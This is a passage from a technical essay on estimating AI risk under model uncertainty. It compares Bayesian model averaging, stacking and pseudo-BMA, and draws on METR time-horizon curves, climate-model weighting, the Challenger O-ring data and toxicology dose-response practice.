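The choice of distance causes a more serious problem. One of George's suggestions is to compare the probabilities that candidates assign to the data. The flat and threshold links assign identical probabilities at the two scores in the invented trial, so this measure treats them as duplicates and would cut their priors to one quarter each, even though they predict 25% and 75% at 0.9, the score that matters. Measuring the distance between predictions at 0.9 avoids this mistake, but it gives the threshold link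 the largest prior, 0.39, and the gradual link the smallest, 0.25, merely because the gradual link lies in the middle. The rule favours isolated candidates, so it would give a large prior to an absurd one.

George presents these constructions as ideas that need more work. He also considers dilution priors unsuitable for comparing two models, since the result for a pair should not depend on which other models are on the list. For a short list of link models, it is probably better to set the priors by hand. The reviewer assigns a prior to each argument and then divides it among the formulas that express that argument. In the malware example, a low ceiling on success and a small share of criminals who can use AI gave the same success rates. If the reviewer regards them as two versions of Group B's scepticism, the two formulas should split one share of the prior. This requires judgment about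 which arguments are distinct, but choosing equal priors also requires judgment.

### Errors that every candidate inherits

All the remedies so far assume that the evaluation score is accurate. Suppose instead that a developer has trained a new AI system on some of the test's questions, a problem evaluators call contamination. The system scores 0.9 but would score 0.7 on questions it had never seen. The scores of the two older systems in the trial were accurate.

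| Candidate | Weight after the trial | Prediction at the reported score, 0.9 | Prediction at the correct score, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| Gradual | 0.50 | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| Average | | 49% | 34% |

The error raises the estimate by 15 points. It can't be detected from the outcome data because the trial did not involve the new system, so BMA would calculate the same weights with or without the error. A reviewer could reach 34% by moving weight to the flat link, but that would be a coincidence.

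Weak elicitation causes the opposite error. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get the best performance out of an AI system, such as writing better instructions, supplying tools or allowing more attempts. If they do too little and report a score of 0.7 for a system capable of 0.9, the reviewer will estimate 34% instead of the 49% that the candidates would average with the right score.

A constant error matters less. If every score is too high by the same amount, in the trial and afterwards, the reviewer can adjust for this by fitting a link with an unknown slope or cut-off. The error does damage when it differs between the systems that supplied the outcome data and the system under review. Contamination is quite likely to cause such a difference, because newer systems have had more opportunity to train on published questions. McGregor and colleagues scored 26 popular benchmarks for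 such weaknesses and found that each had significant risks in at least one of five areas, which include correctness and how well the benchmark holds up over time.

The usual check for contamination is to compare results on public and private tasks. METR did this for its own suite, about 15% of which is public. For most AI systems, removing the public tasks changed the time horizon by no more than 10%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, it cut the estimate from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the difference came from a few optimisation tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The check can therefore give reason to suspect contamination but can't confirm it or rule it out, and it leaves the evaluator with fewer tasks.

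Candidates can agree on an estimate and all be wrong, because their agreement does not reveal errors in the data they share. METR fitted eleven alternatives to its standard curve, and the 50% time horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. All twelve curves relied on the same figures for how long each task takes a person. METR found those figures noisy, with 80% of individual timings within a factor of three of the true length. One rough correction for the noise would lower the horizons of the leading systems by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

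Agreement among estimates is weak evidence when they rely on the same data. Suppose nine estimates of the same risk each have an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If half of each estimate's error variance comes from a score they all use, that figure rises to 7.5 points, and adding more estimates could not bring it below about 7.1. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios draw on only two benchmarks, so an inflated Cybench score would distort many of them in the same direction.

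If the reviewer enters a range of scores into every candidate model instead of a single score, the final risk range widens to reflect uncertainty about the score. However, the reviewer cannot correct the estimate without some evidence about the direction and size of the error in the scores. That evidence has to come from outside the candidate set, for instance from new private tasks or from a second team that tries to get better performance from the AI.

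### How climate science weights overlapping models

Climate researchers have dealt with several of these problems at once, and much of what they learned applies to link models. Their projections come from dozens of climate models, built by institutions that share ideas and often code. Researchers have traditionally weighted each model equally. Knutti and colleagues object that some models simulate almost no Arctic sea ice today, while others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now, and that neither kind is suitable for predicting when the ice will disappear.

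Their alternative gives climate model $i$ the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between model $i$'s output and observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between the outputs of models $i$ and $j$. The numerator is larger for models that fit the observations better. The denominator is roughly the number of versions of the model in the collection. It is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and equals 2 for each of two identical models, so each of the pair gets half the weight. If a reviewer used this denominator to set the priors in the invented example and treated the gradual and threshold links as distinct, the second flat link would have no effect and the averaged risk would return to 0.49.

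The constant $\sigma_D$ sets how much a poor fit lowers a model's weight, and $\sigma_S$ sets how close two models must be to count as similar. Because $D_i$ is an average distance, copying every observation five times would leave it unchanged, whereas BMA weights become more extreme as observations accumulate. Protection against overconfidence comes from the choice of $\sigma_D$, for which Knutti and colleagues found no objective rule.

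They chose $\sigma_D$ with a *perfect-model test*. They treated each climate model in turn as the real Earth, weighted the others by their agreement with its simulated past, and checked whether its simulated future fell inside the predicted 5–95% range. About 90% of the futures should fall inside, but this happened only when $\sigma_D$ was at least 0.37, because smaller values made the ranges too narrow. With one model per institution, which removes most near-copies, the test gave a value of 0.57 and ranges about 20% wider.

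The team applied the method to September Arctic sea ice under a moderate-emissions scenario. It measured each model's fit on average ice extent from 1980 to 2013, the trend in ice extent, monthly temperatures and their year-to-year variation. The unweighted models were inconclusive about 2100, while the weighted ones projected an almost ice-free September, with a very likely range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. Weighting on any one of the four measures alone gave a decline that was either similar to the unweighted average or faster.

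Two years later, Knutti and one of his co-authors contributed to a more cautious review, *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019). It found that the results of attempts to correct for overlap were very sensitive to the variable, region, period and set of observations. Choosing climate models by fit without considering overlap could even give a worse average than choosing them at random. According to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, choosing climate models to predict one variable well worsened the estimates of other variables and made the uncertainty ranges too narrow.

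A good fit to the past may also be irrelevant to the future. In one set of perfect-model tests that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, choosing climate models by their average past temperature improved projections for this century, but choosing them by their past temperature trend improved only the fit to the past. Two climate models tuned to match the same observations of today's climate can still respond very differently to more carbon dioxide.

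Similar output is also an imperfect sign of overlap. Two climate models built separately may resemble each other because both are right, and a formula that measures only the distance between them would penalise them for it. For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend the simpler rule of using one climate model per institution, with two exceptions: near-copies from different institutions are removed, and clearly distinct models from the same institution are kept. The nearest equivalent for link models is to give each argument, rather than each model, one share of the prior.

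They discourage weighting unless the analyst has tested it on data not used to set the weights. As a naive rule of thumb, they suggest about ten data points per model. Three link models would therefore need about thirty, but the invented trial provides little more than two if teams with the same AI system have much in common. Climate researchers have decades of observations and still disagree about whether weighting helps, so climate science gives less support to BMA for AI risk than one might expect from its record.

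The perfect-model test is easy to copy, because the reviewer can simulate a trial from each candidate in turn. When the gradual link is true, typical results at the two tested scores give an averaged risk of 48% at a score of 0.9, close to the true 47.5%. When the threshold link is true, the average is 50% but the true rate is 75%. When the flat link is true, the average is again 50%, and the true rate is 25%. In these last two cases, simulating more teams at the same two scores does not reduce the error. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that a method can succeed on simulated truths and still fail on the real one, because models that share a bias are more like one another than like the real world.

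## When the candidates fit equally well but predict different risks

In the invented trial, the flat and threshold links tied, and adding more teams at the same two scores could not have separated them. An exact tie is an extreme case, but the same problem arises whenever a reviewer applies link models to scores that have no outcome data. If two models make the same predictions wherever there are data, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however large the trial.

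Such candidates are easy to construct. Take the gradual link from the invented example and let it bend just after the highest tested score:

$$P(s) = 0.25 + 0.25\,s + k\,\max(0,\; s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the evaluation score. The last term is zero for every score up to 0.5, so the trial leaves the posterior distribution of $k$ the same as its prior. Yet the success rate at a score of 0.9 is 47.5% if $k$ is 0, about 75% if $k$ is 0.7 and about 25% if $k$ is −0.55. Testing ten more AI systems with scores below 0.5 would not narrow that range.

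Candidates that nearly tie at the tested score are almost as hard to tell apart as those that tie exactly. Suppose one candidate predicts 35% success at that score and another predicts 36%. If the first is right, a trial needs more than 10,000 attempts before the typical Bayes factor in its favour reaches 10. Even then, the result would only show which candidate is closer to the true success rate at the tested score. Since none of the candidates is likely to be the true process, the one that is closer at a score of 0.5 could easily be further off at 0.9.

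### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. These joints were sealed with rubber O-rings, which work poorly in the cold. The temperature at launch was about 31°F (−1°C). Engineers had O-ring data from 23 earlier flights, the coldest of which launched at 53°F (12°C).

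In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) fitted a logistic curve to the 23 flights. Each flight had six primary O-rings in these joints, and 9 of the 138 rings showed heat damage. When extended to 31°F, the curve gives each ring an 82% chance of damage.

A step function fits the same flights about as well as the logistic curve. On the four flights launched below 65°F, 5 of 24 rings showed damage, compared with 4 of 114 on the warmer flights. A step from 3.5% to 21% below 65°F makes the data about 1.8 times as probable as the best logistic curve does, and it predicts a 21% chance of damage per ring at 31°F. This comparison favors the step because its position and both its rates were fitted to the data. But 23 flights give little reason to reject it, and the two curves' predictions at 31°F differ by a factor of four.

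Draper's 1995 paper used the shuttle data to illustrate uncertainty about the form of a statistical model. He averaged over several curve forms and several sets of predictors, so his prediction at 31°F included uncertainty that any single curve would have left out. But an average includes only the forms chosen for it, so averaging smooth curves would still have left out the step.

The chance of damage also differed from the chance of disaster, because a damaged ring does not always leak and each joint had a second ring behind the first. Dalal and his co-authors therefore had to estimate the chances of a leak and of the second ring failing. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at least 2% at 60°F, which is inside the observed range.

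The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature for which they had data. Their managers overruled them. Either curve supports the engineers' concern. Both put the probability of damage below 5% at 70°F and several times higher at 31°F.

### METR's curves for task length

The best comparison of rival curves on real AI evaluation data is in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note from March. METR's curve relates the length of a task, in human working time, to an AI system's chance of completing it. If $t$ is the task's length, the chance of success is

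$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a shallow curve with a slope of roughly 0.6. The curve predicts that doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so it cannot test predictions for much longer tasks.

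Two numbers determine the whole curve, so results at one end affect the estimates at the other. An earlier article from METR explains that a system can get better at tasks it usually fails and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes shallower. The March note describes a different case, in which AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep curve might give a system a 99.9% chance of success on such a task, so each failure divides that curve's likelihood by 1,000, and the fitting procedure chooses a shallower curve. As a check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only turned failures into successes, the system's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

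METR tried eleven alternatives to the standard logistic curve. One used a single slope for all AI systems. Another multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and a third treated repeated attempts at the same task as dependent. Two replaced the logistic with other S-shaped curves, the Weibull and the Cauchy, the latter of which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Two more fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by minimizing squared error, which reduces the influence of surprising failures. The remaining four smoothed the observed success rates in different ways, without assuming a formula.

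When METR tested the curves on left-out families of tasks, the single-slope logistic curve did best by both squared error and likelihood. A local smoothing method, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic curves were close behind.

These similar scores came with quite different horizons. For Opus 4.6, the single slope gave about 8.4 hours, the Weibull curve about 11 and the standard curve 12. Across all methods, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Estimates for earlier systems generally varied less, because their horizons lay well inside the range of task lengths. The Opus 4.6 horizon was closest to the edge of that range, where the data constrain the curve least.

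A more flexible curve can still be worth using where there are data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out results better. Cross-validation can detect a flat stretch like this because many tasks fall within it, but it cannot detect one at 100 hours if no task is that long.

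### Why the choice of tasks matters more

METR thinks the largest source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the suite, not the choice of curve. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and they also differ in subject and messiness. If the tasks of about ten hours happen to suit AI systems, the estimated horizon will be too long whichever curve the analyst fits.

The sampling of tasks can create more uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, compared with a factor of 1.5 between curves. The interval reflects chance in which tasks were sampled, but not the choice of curve.

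A change METR made to its suite two months before the note also provides direct evidence. The January 2026 update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but kept the same formula. METR reported that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because horizons rose for recent systems and fell for older ones, growth looked faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

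Averaging over METR's twelve curves would miss nearly all of this, since every curve uses the same tasks. It would also miss nearly all of the effect of errors in human task times. After METR's rough correction for these errors, four of the curves give 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 between 6.8 and 7.9 hours, a much narrower range than before.

In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing task suite. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some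 capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Testing on longer tasks is the right way to avoid extrapolation, because it replaces a guess about the curve with an observation. But adding open-ended tasks also changes what the horizon measures, so a reviewer cannot simply enter the new horizons into a link model fitted to the old ones.

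### Four growth curves that fit the same history

A reviewer estimating next year's risk also needs a curve from release date to capability. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, compared four shapes for this curve. It treats the tasks like exam questions, so each AI system has an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but with a lot of scatter. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task almost five times as long.

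In the first version, ability rose in a straight line, which corresponds to steady exponential growth in the time horizon. Ability accelerated in the second version (a quadratic) and the third (a power law), and levelled off in the fourth. The reanalysis scored each version by leave-one-out prediction, summing the logarithms of the probabilities that the version gave to results left out of its fit. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, and how much this affects the weights depends on the weighting method. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.067 for all four.

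The versions' forecasts were very different. The version that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while an even mix of the two accelerating versions reached 125 years of human work, at 80% success, in about 2030 or 2031. Whether "80% success" referred to a typical task of that length or to one drawn at random changed the forecast by less than a year, even though the two definitions give present-day horizons that differ by roughly a factor of ten.

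Someone on METR's side objected that the data go back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and that some of the four shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. They guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The objection was reasonable, because older data can separate growth curves that look alike over two years. When the reanalysis was refitted with the older systems included, the largest gap between scores shrank to about 3 points, and the Brier score was 0.064.

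The longer history also showed a kink in 2024, around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that none of the smooth curves fit well. In the reanalysis, this is a reason to prefer recent data. It also suggests that the set of candidates is open, since a curve that missed the last change of pace may miss the next one too.

Past data can still rule out some curve shapes. When METR compared trends for systems released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve is harder to exclude because its early part looks like an exponential. METR warns that when such a curve is fitted to the early part alone, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

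A calculation shows why the forecasts differ so much. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours today and the next doubling takes four months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in the first row of the table, and 10% more in the last row.

| Later doublings | Time taken by the last two doublings | Time until a one-month horizon | Time until a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter each time | 9.4 months | 13 months | 31 months |
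| Always four months | 8.0 months | 15 months | 57 months |
| 10% longer each time | 6.9 months | 17 months | 117 months |

A month here is 167 working hours. The three histories differ by two and a half months over the last two doublings, which would be hard to detect when only a few systems mark each doubling and each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two. Their forecasts for a one-month horizon are still close together, but the slowest takes almost four times as long as the fastest to reach a 125-year horizon. METR gives a real example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose date for the first automated coder can move anywhere from 2028 to 2050 depending on the assumed rate at which doublings get easier or harder.

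Errors in the level of the horizons affect such forecasts much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 is about five months' growth. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but ErnestScribbler did not test for this bias.

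Errors affect a threshold link in the opposite way. If the link jumps at a horizon of 24 hours, an error of a factor of 2.3 determines whether a system measured at 12 hours is already past the jump, while the growth curve does not affect today's risk. A reviewer should therefore ask which error matters for the question being asked before deciding where to add candidates.

### From capability to harm

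METR's curves and the four growth curves all describe capability and don't predict harm. A risk estimate also needs a link model, which adds its own uncertainty and is based on far less data.

The gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work is already large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished system to users. A link model that uses only task length would give both kinds the same prediction.

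Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap is definitional, because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures and compared them with an extrapolation rather than with measured horizons. Even allowing for this, the benchmark seems to overstate performance in real work several-fold, which is more than the difference between any two of METR's curves.

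Harm is a further step away, as it was with the O-rings. The high test scores of mid-2025 AI systems had no clear counterpart in the biology trial. This kind of uncertainty grows with each step in the chain. If the capability forecast could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the link by an independent factor of 3, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 3.7, assuming both errors are roughly normal on a log scale.

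### How regulators average dose–response curves

Toxicologists have long had the same problem with chemicals. They give animals fairly high doses, because a low dose would harm too few of them to notice, and then have to estimate what much smaller doses do to people. Several curves usually fit the animal data about equally well but predict different risks at low doses.

Suppose two curves both put the extra risk at 10% for a dose of 1 unit. Below that dose, risk is proportional to the dose on the first curve and to the square of the dose on the second. The dose that carries a risk of one in a million is 0.00001 units on the first curve and about 0.003 on the second, over 300 times as much. An average of the two would depend almost entirely on their weights, and an experiment with a few hundred animals could not produce trustworthy weights for such low doses.

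Regulators therefore estimate something easier, the *benchmark dose*, which is the dose that produces a small but measurable change, often an extra risk of 10%. It lies within or close to the range of tested doses, where curves that fit the data also tend to agree with each other. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended Bayesian model averaging (BMA) for estimating it in its 2022 guidance. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) benchmark dose software has offered BMA for yes-or-no outcomes since 2018. Both agencies use a value from the lower end of the uncertainty range as a cautious starting point.

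The agencies then go from the starting dose to lower doses using a stated rule instead of a fitted curve. A common rule divides the starting dose by 100, with a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. For many substances that cause cancer, the EPA draws a straight line from the starting point down to zero. These rules are policy choices, and critics can dispute them openly. If the agencies used the averaged curve to estimate doses down to a one-in-a-million risk, an equally important choice would be hidden in the model priors.

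In the invented trial, the choice of prior matters less for scores close to the data. As the prior on the threshold link rises from 0% to 90%, the averaged success rate at a score of 0.9 rises from 40% to 70%, a difference of 30 percentage points. At a score of 0.6, just above the highest tested score, it falls from 35% to 26%, a difference of 9 points. The second difference is smaller partly because the threshold is fixed at 0.8, and a jump at 0.55 would remove this advantage. But if the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, there would be only a one-in-five chance that it was below 0.6, compared with four in five that it was below 0.9.

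The second half of the regulators' method, drawing a straight line from the starting point to zero, transfers less well. Toxicologists have data on both sides of the gap, because untreated animals show what happens at a dose of zero. A reviewer of AI systems has to extrapolate upwards from the starting point, with no data on the far side. The straight line also stops being cautious in that direction if the true curve gets steeper as it rises. Such a curve lies below the line at low doses, where the line overstates the risk, but above it beyond the starting point, where the line understates the risk.

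The tested range also goes out of date quickly. GPT-5 came out partway through the biology trial, and Opus 4.6, released six months later, had a horizon more than three times as long. To keep new systems close to the tested range, evaluators would have to run trials about as often as developers release much stronger systems.

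## When no candidate is true: stacking and other ways to set weights

Frequent trials would keep the newest AI systems close to the tested range, but every link model on the list would still be a simplification. When the list doesn't include the true model, more data can make BMA weights more extreme without making them more reliable.

### The closest candidate takes all the weight

As data accumulate, BMA moves the weight to the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real process. If the real process produces outcome $y$ with probability $g(y)$ and a candidate gives it probability $f(y)$, the divergence is

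$$D(g, f) = \sum_y g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average amount by which a candidate's log probability for an outcome falls below the true log probability, with outcomes weighted by how often they occur. It is zero only when the candidate matches the real process. If 31% of attempts really succeed, a candidate that predicts 25% has a divergence of about 0.009 per attempt, and so does one that predicts 37.5%.

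Small differences in divergence add up over many observations. In the test by Yao and colleagues with eight normal candidates and a true mean of 3.4, the divergence is 0.08 for the candidate with mean 3 and 0.18 for the one with mean 4. After 200 observations, the typical odds in favor of the candidate with mean 3 over the one with mean 4 are $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to one. BMA then predicts a mean of 3, and more data will not move the prediction to 3.4.

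Even this limited guarantee can fail. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted regressions that assumed constant noise to simulated data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models.

### Near-certainty about equally wrong candidates

Suppose that the true link in the invented trial rises with a slope of 0.12, so that 27.4% of teams succeed at a score of 0.2 and 31% at a score of 0.5. The reviewer has listed only the flat link and the gradual link with its slope of 0.25. Both are wrong by almost exactly the same divergence, so a sensible method would leave their weights near a half. BMA does the opposite as the trial grows:

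| Teams at each score | Share of trials in which one candidate gets a weight above 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 88% |

Which candidate wins depends on chance. At a score of 0.9, the true success rate is 35.8%, but a reviewer with a large trial would usually report either about 25% or about 47.5%, with great confidence either way.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, worked out when this happens. In their simplest case, the coin is fair, but one candidate model puts the chance of heads at 40% and the other puts it at 60%. After 1,000 tosses, one of the two models has a posterior probability above 0.99 in about 73% of experiments. After a million tosses, this happens in over 99% of experiments.

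If the 40% candidate is replaced with one at 42%, the new candidate is slightly less wrong than its rival, and its probability approaches 1 as tosses accumulate. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse candidate still has a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of experiments. The chance of such a mistake is above 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem arises when the candidates err in opposite directions. If both put the chance of heads too low, the better one dominates.

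Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods for inferring family trees of species from genetic sequences often give probabilities at or near 100%. The first such analysis gave its tree of great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the sequence. Biologists now commonly print these probabilities only when they fall below 100%, because most are 100%.

Economics has a similar case. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the US economy, in which one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. They built 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the original data and recalculated the probabilities for each. In 35% of the datasets, some version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions did so across those datasets.

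They then derived how much the log Bayes factor varies from sample to sample. For two linear regressions that both assume a noise variance of $\sigma^2$ when the true variance is $\sigma_*^2$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma_*^4}{2\sigma^4}\,\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\hat\mu_k$ is the closest that candidate $k$ can come to the true averages, and the matrix $H_k$ turns the data into that candidate's fitted values. The first term is large when the candidates approximate the truth in very different ways. The second is large when each is flexible in ways that the other is not. Both terms grow if the candidates assume too little noise.

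This result counts against using a short list of sharply different link models, which is what a reviewer gets by writing one model for each argument. Draper had advised analysts to "stake out the corners in the model space". Oelrich and colleagues reply that this works if the analyst can also fill the space between the corners, and that a few isolated models are likely to produce overconfident weights.

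With only 80 attempts, the more immediate danger is underestimating the noise, which happens with a binomial distribution when teams in the same group tend to succeed or fail together.

Resampling is an easy way to check how stable the weights are. If the reviewer redraws the teams at each score with replacement and recalculates the three-link weights, the gradual link's weight falls between about 0.02 and 0.98 in 95% of the redraws, compared with 0.50 on the actual data. A reader's comment under the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), which shares its title with the paper, recommends also averaging the posteriors over the resampled datasets, a method called BayesBag. This moves a weight that reached 0.99 by chance back towards the middle, but it cannot add information that the trial did not collect.

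### Weights from held-out predictions

*Stacking* chooses the weights that make the combined prediction best. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. The usual measure of success is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened. The procedure has four steps:

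1. Leave out one observation $y_i$, fit every candidate to the remaining data $y_{-i}$, and record the probability $q_{ik} = p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$ that each candidate $k$ gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for all $n$ observations, which produces a table with $n$ rows and one column per candidate.
3. Find the weights, none negative and summing to one, that maximise the average log score of the combination:

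$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(w_1\,q_{i1} + w_2\,q_{i2} + \dots + w_K\,q_{iK}\bigr)$$

4. Fit every candidate to all the data and average their predictions using $\hat w$.

Refitting every candidate $n$ times can be slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each candidate once and reweight its posterior draws, giving more weight to draws that assigned the omitted observation a low probability. A few draws can then dominate the result, so their software replaces the largest 20% of these weights with smoothed values from a generalised Pareto distribution. If the shape parameter of that distribution exceeds 0.7, the approximation is unreliable and the analyst should refit the candidate without that observation.

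*Pseudo-BMA* uses the same table but scores the candidates separately. The analyst adds up the logarithms in each column and converts the totals into weights:

$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}_k = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(\widehat{\text{elpd}}_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\widehat{\text{elpd}}_j)}$$

The abbreviation stands for expected log predictive density. The formula resembles BMA with the marginal likelihood replaced by a product of leave-one-out probabilities. The resulting weights are much less sensitive to wide parameter priors, because each candidate is fitted to $n-1$ observations before it is used to predict the remaining one. In the logit example, widening the slope prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 cut the Bayes factor tenfold, but the leave-one-out ratio of the gradual link to the flat link is about 0.85 with either prior.

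*Pseudo-BMA+* also allows for the small number of observations. The analyst draws random shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ that sum to one, from a Dirichlet distribution that treats all observations alike, and uses them to reweight the rows of the table:

$$w_{k,b} = \frac{\exp\left(n\sum_i \alpha_{i,b}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(n\sum_i \alpha_{i,b}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_j)\right)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{k,b}$$

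Each draw $b$ imitates a slightly different dataset. Averaging over $B$ draws pulls the weights away from 0 and 1.

### How 6 points become 400 to 1

The two pseudo-BMA methods can give very different weights. In the LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data, the leave-one-out scores of four growth curves were within about 6 points of one another, and the analyst regarded the fits as equal. Pseudo-BMA would turn a 6-point gap into odds of $e^6$, or about 400 to 1. Even the 3-point gap from the refit with older AI systems would give odds of 20 to 1.

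The conversion is misleading because it leaves out the noise in the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 6 points come from 6,000 results. The leading curve then gave each result a probability only 0.1% higher, on average, than the other curve did. If the difference on a single result typically varies by 0.1, the total has a standard error of 7.7, so a gap of 6 could easily be chance. Pseudo-BMA gives the leading curve a weight of 0.998, and pseudo-BMA+ gives it about 0.77, or odds of roughly 3 to 1. If the results are related, the noise is larger still, and the analyst should reweight whole families of tasks instead of single attempts.

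### How the methods performed in simulations

In the test with eight normal candidates, stacking put weight on several candidates and predicted new data better than BMA except in extremely small samples. It could not recover the true distribution because no weighted mixture of those candidates matches it exactly.

The older form of stacking, which uses only average predictions, matched the mean of 3.4 just as well but often produced an odd distribution. For example, putting 66% of the weight on the candidate with mean 1 and 34% on the one with mean 8 gives a mean of about 3.4 but predicts that values near 3.4 are rare. A reviewer who cares about the chance of very bad outcomes should therefore stack distributions rather than averages.

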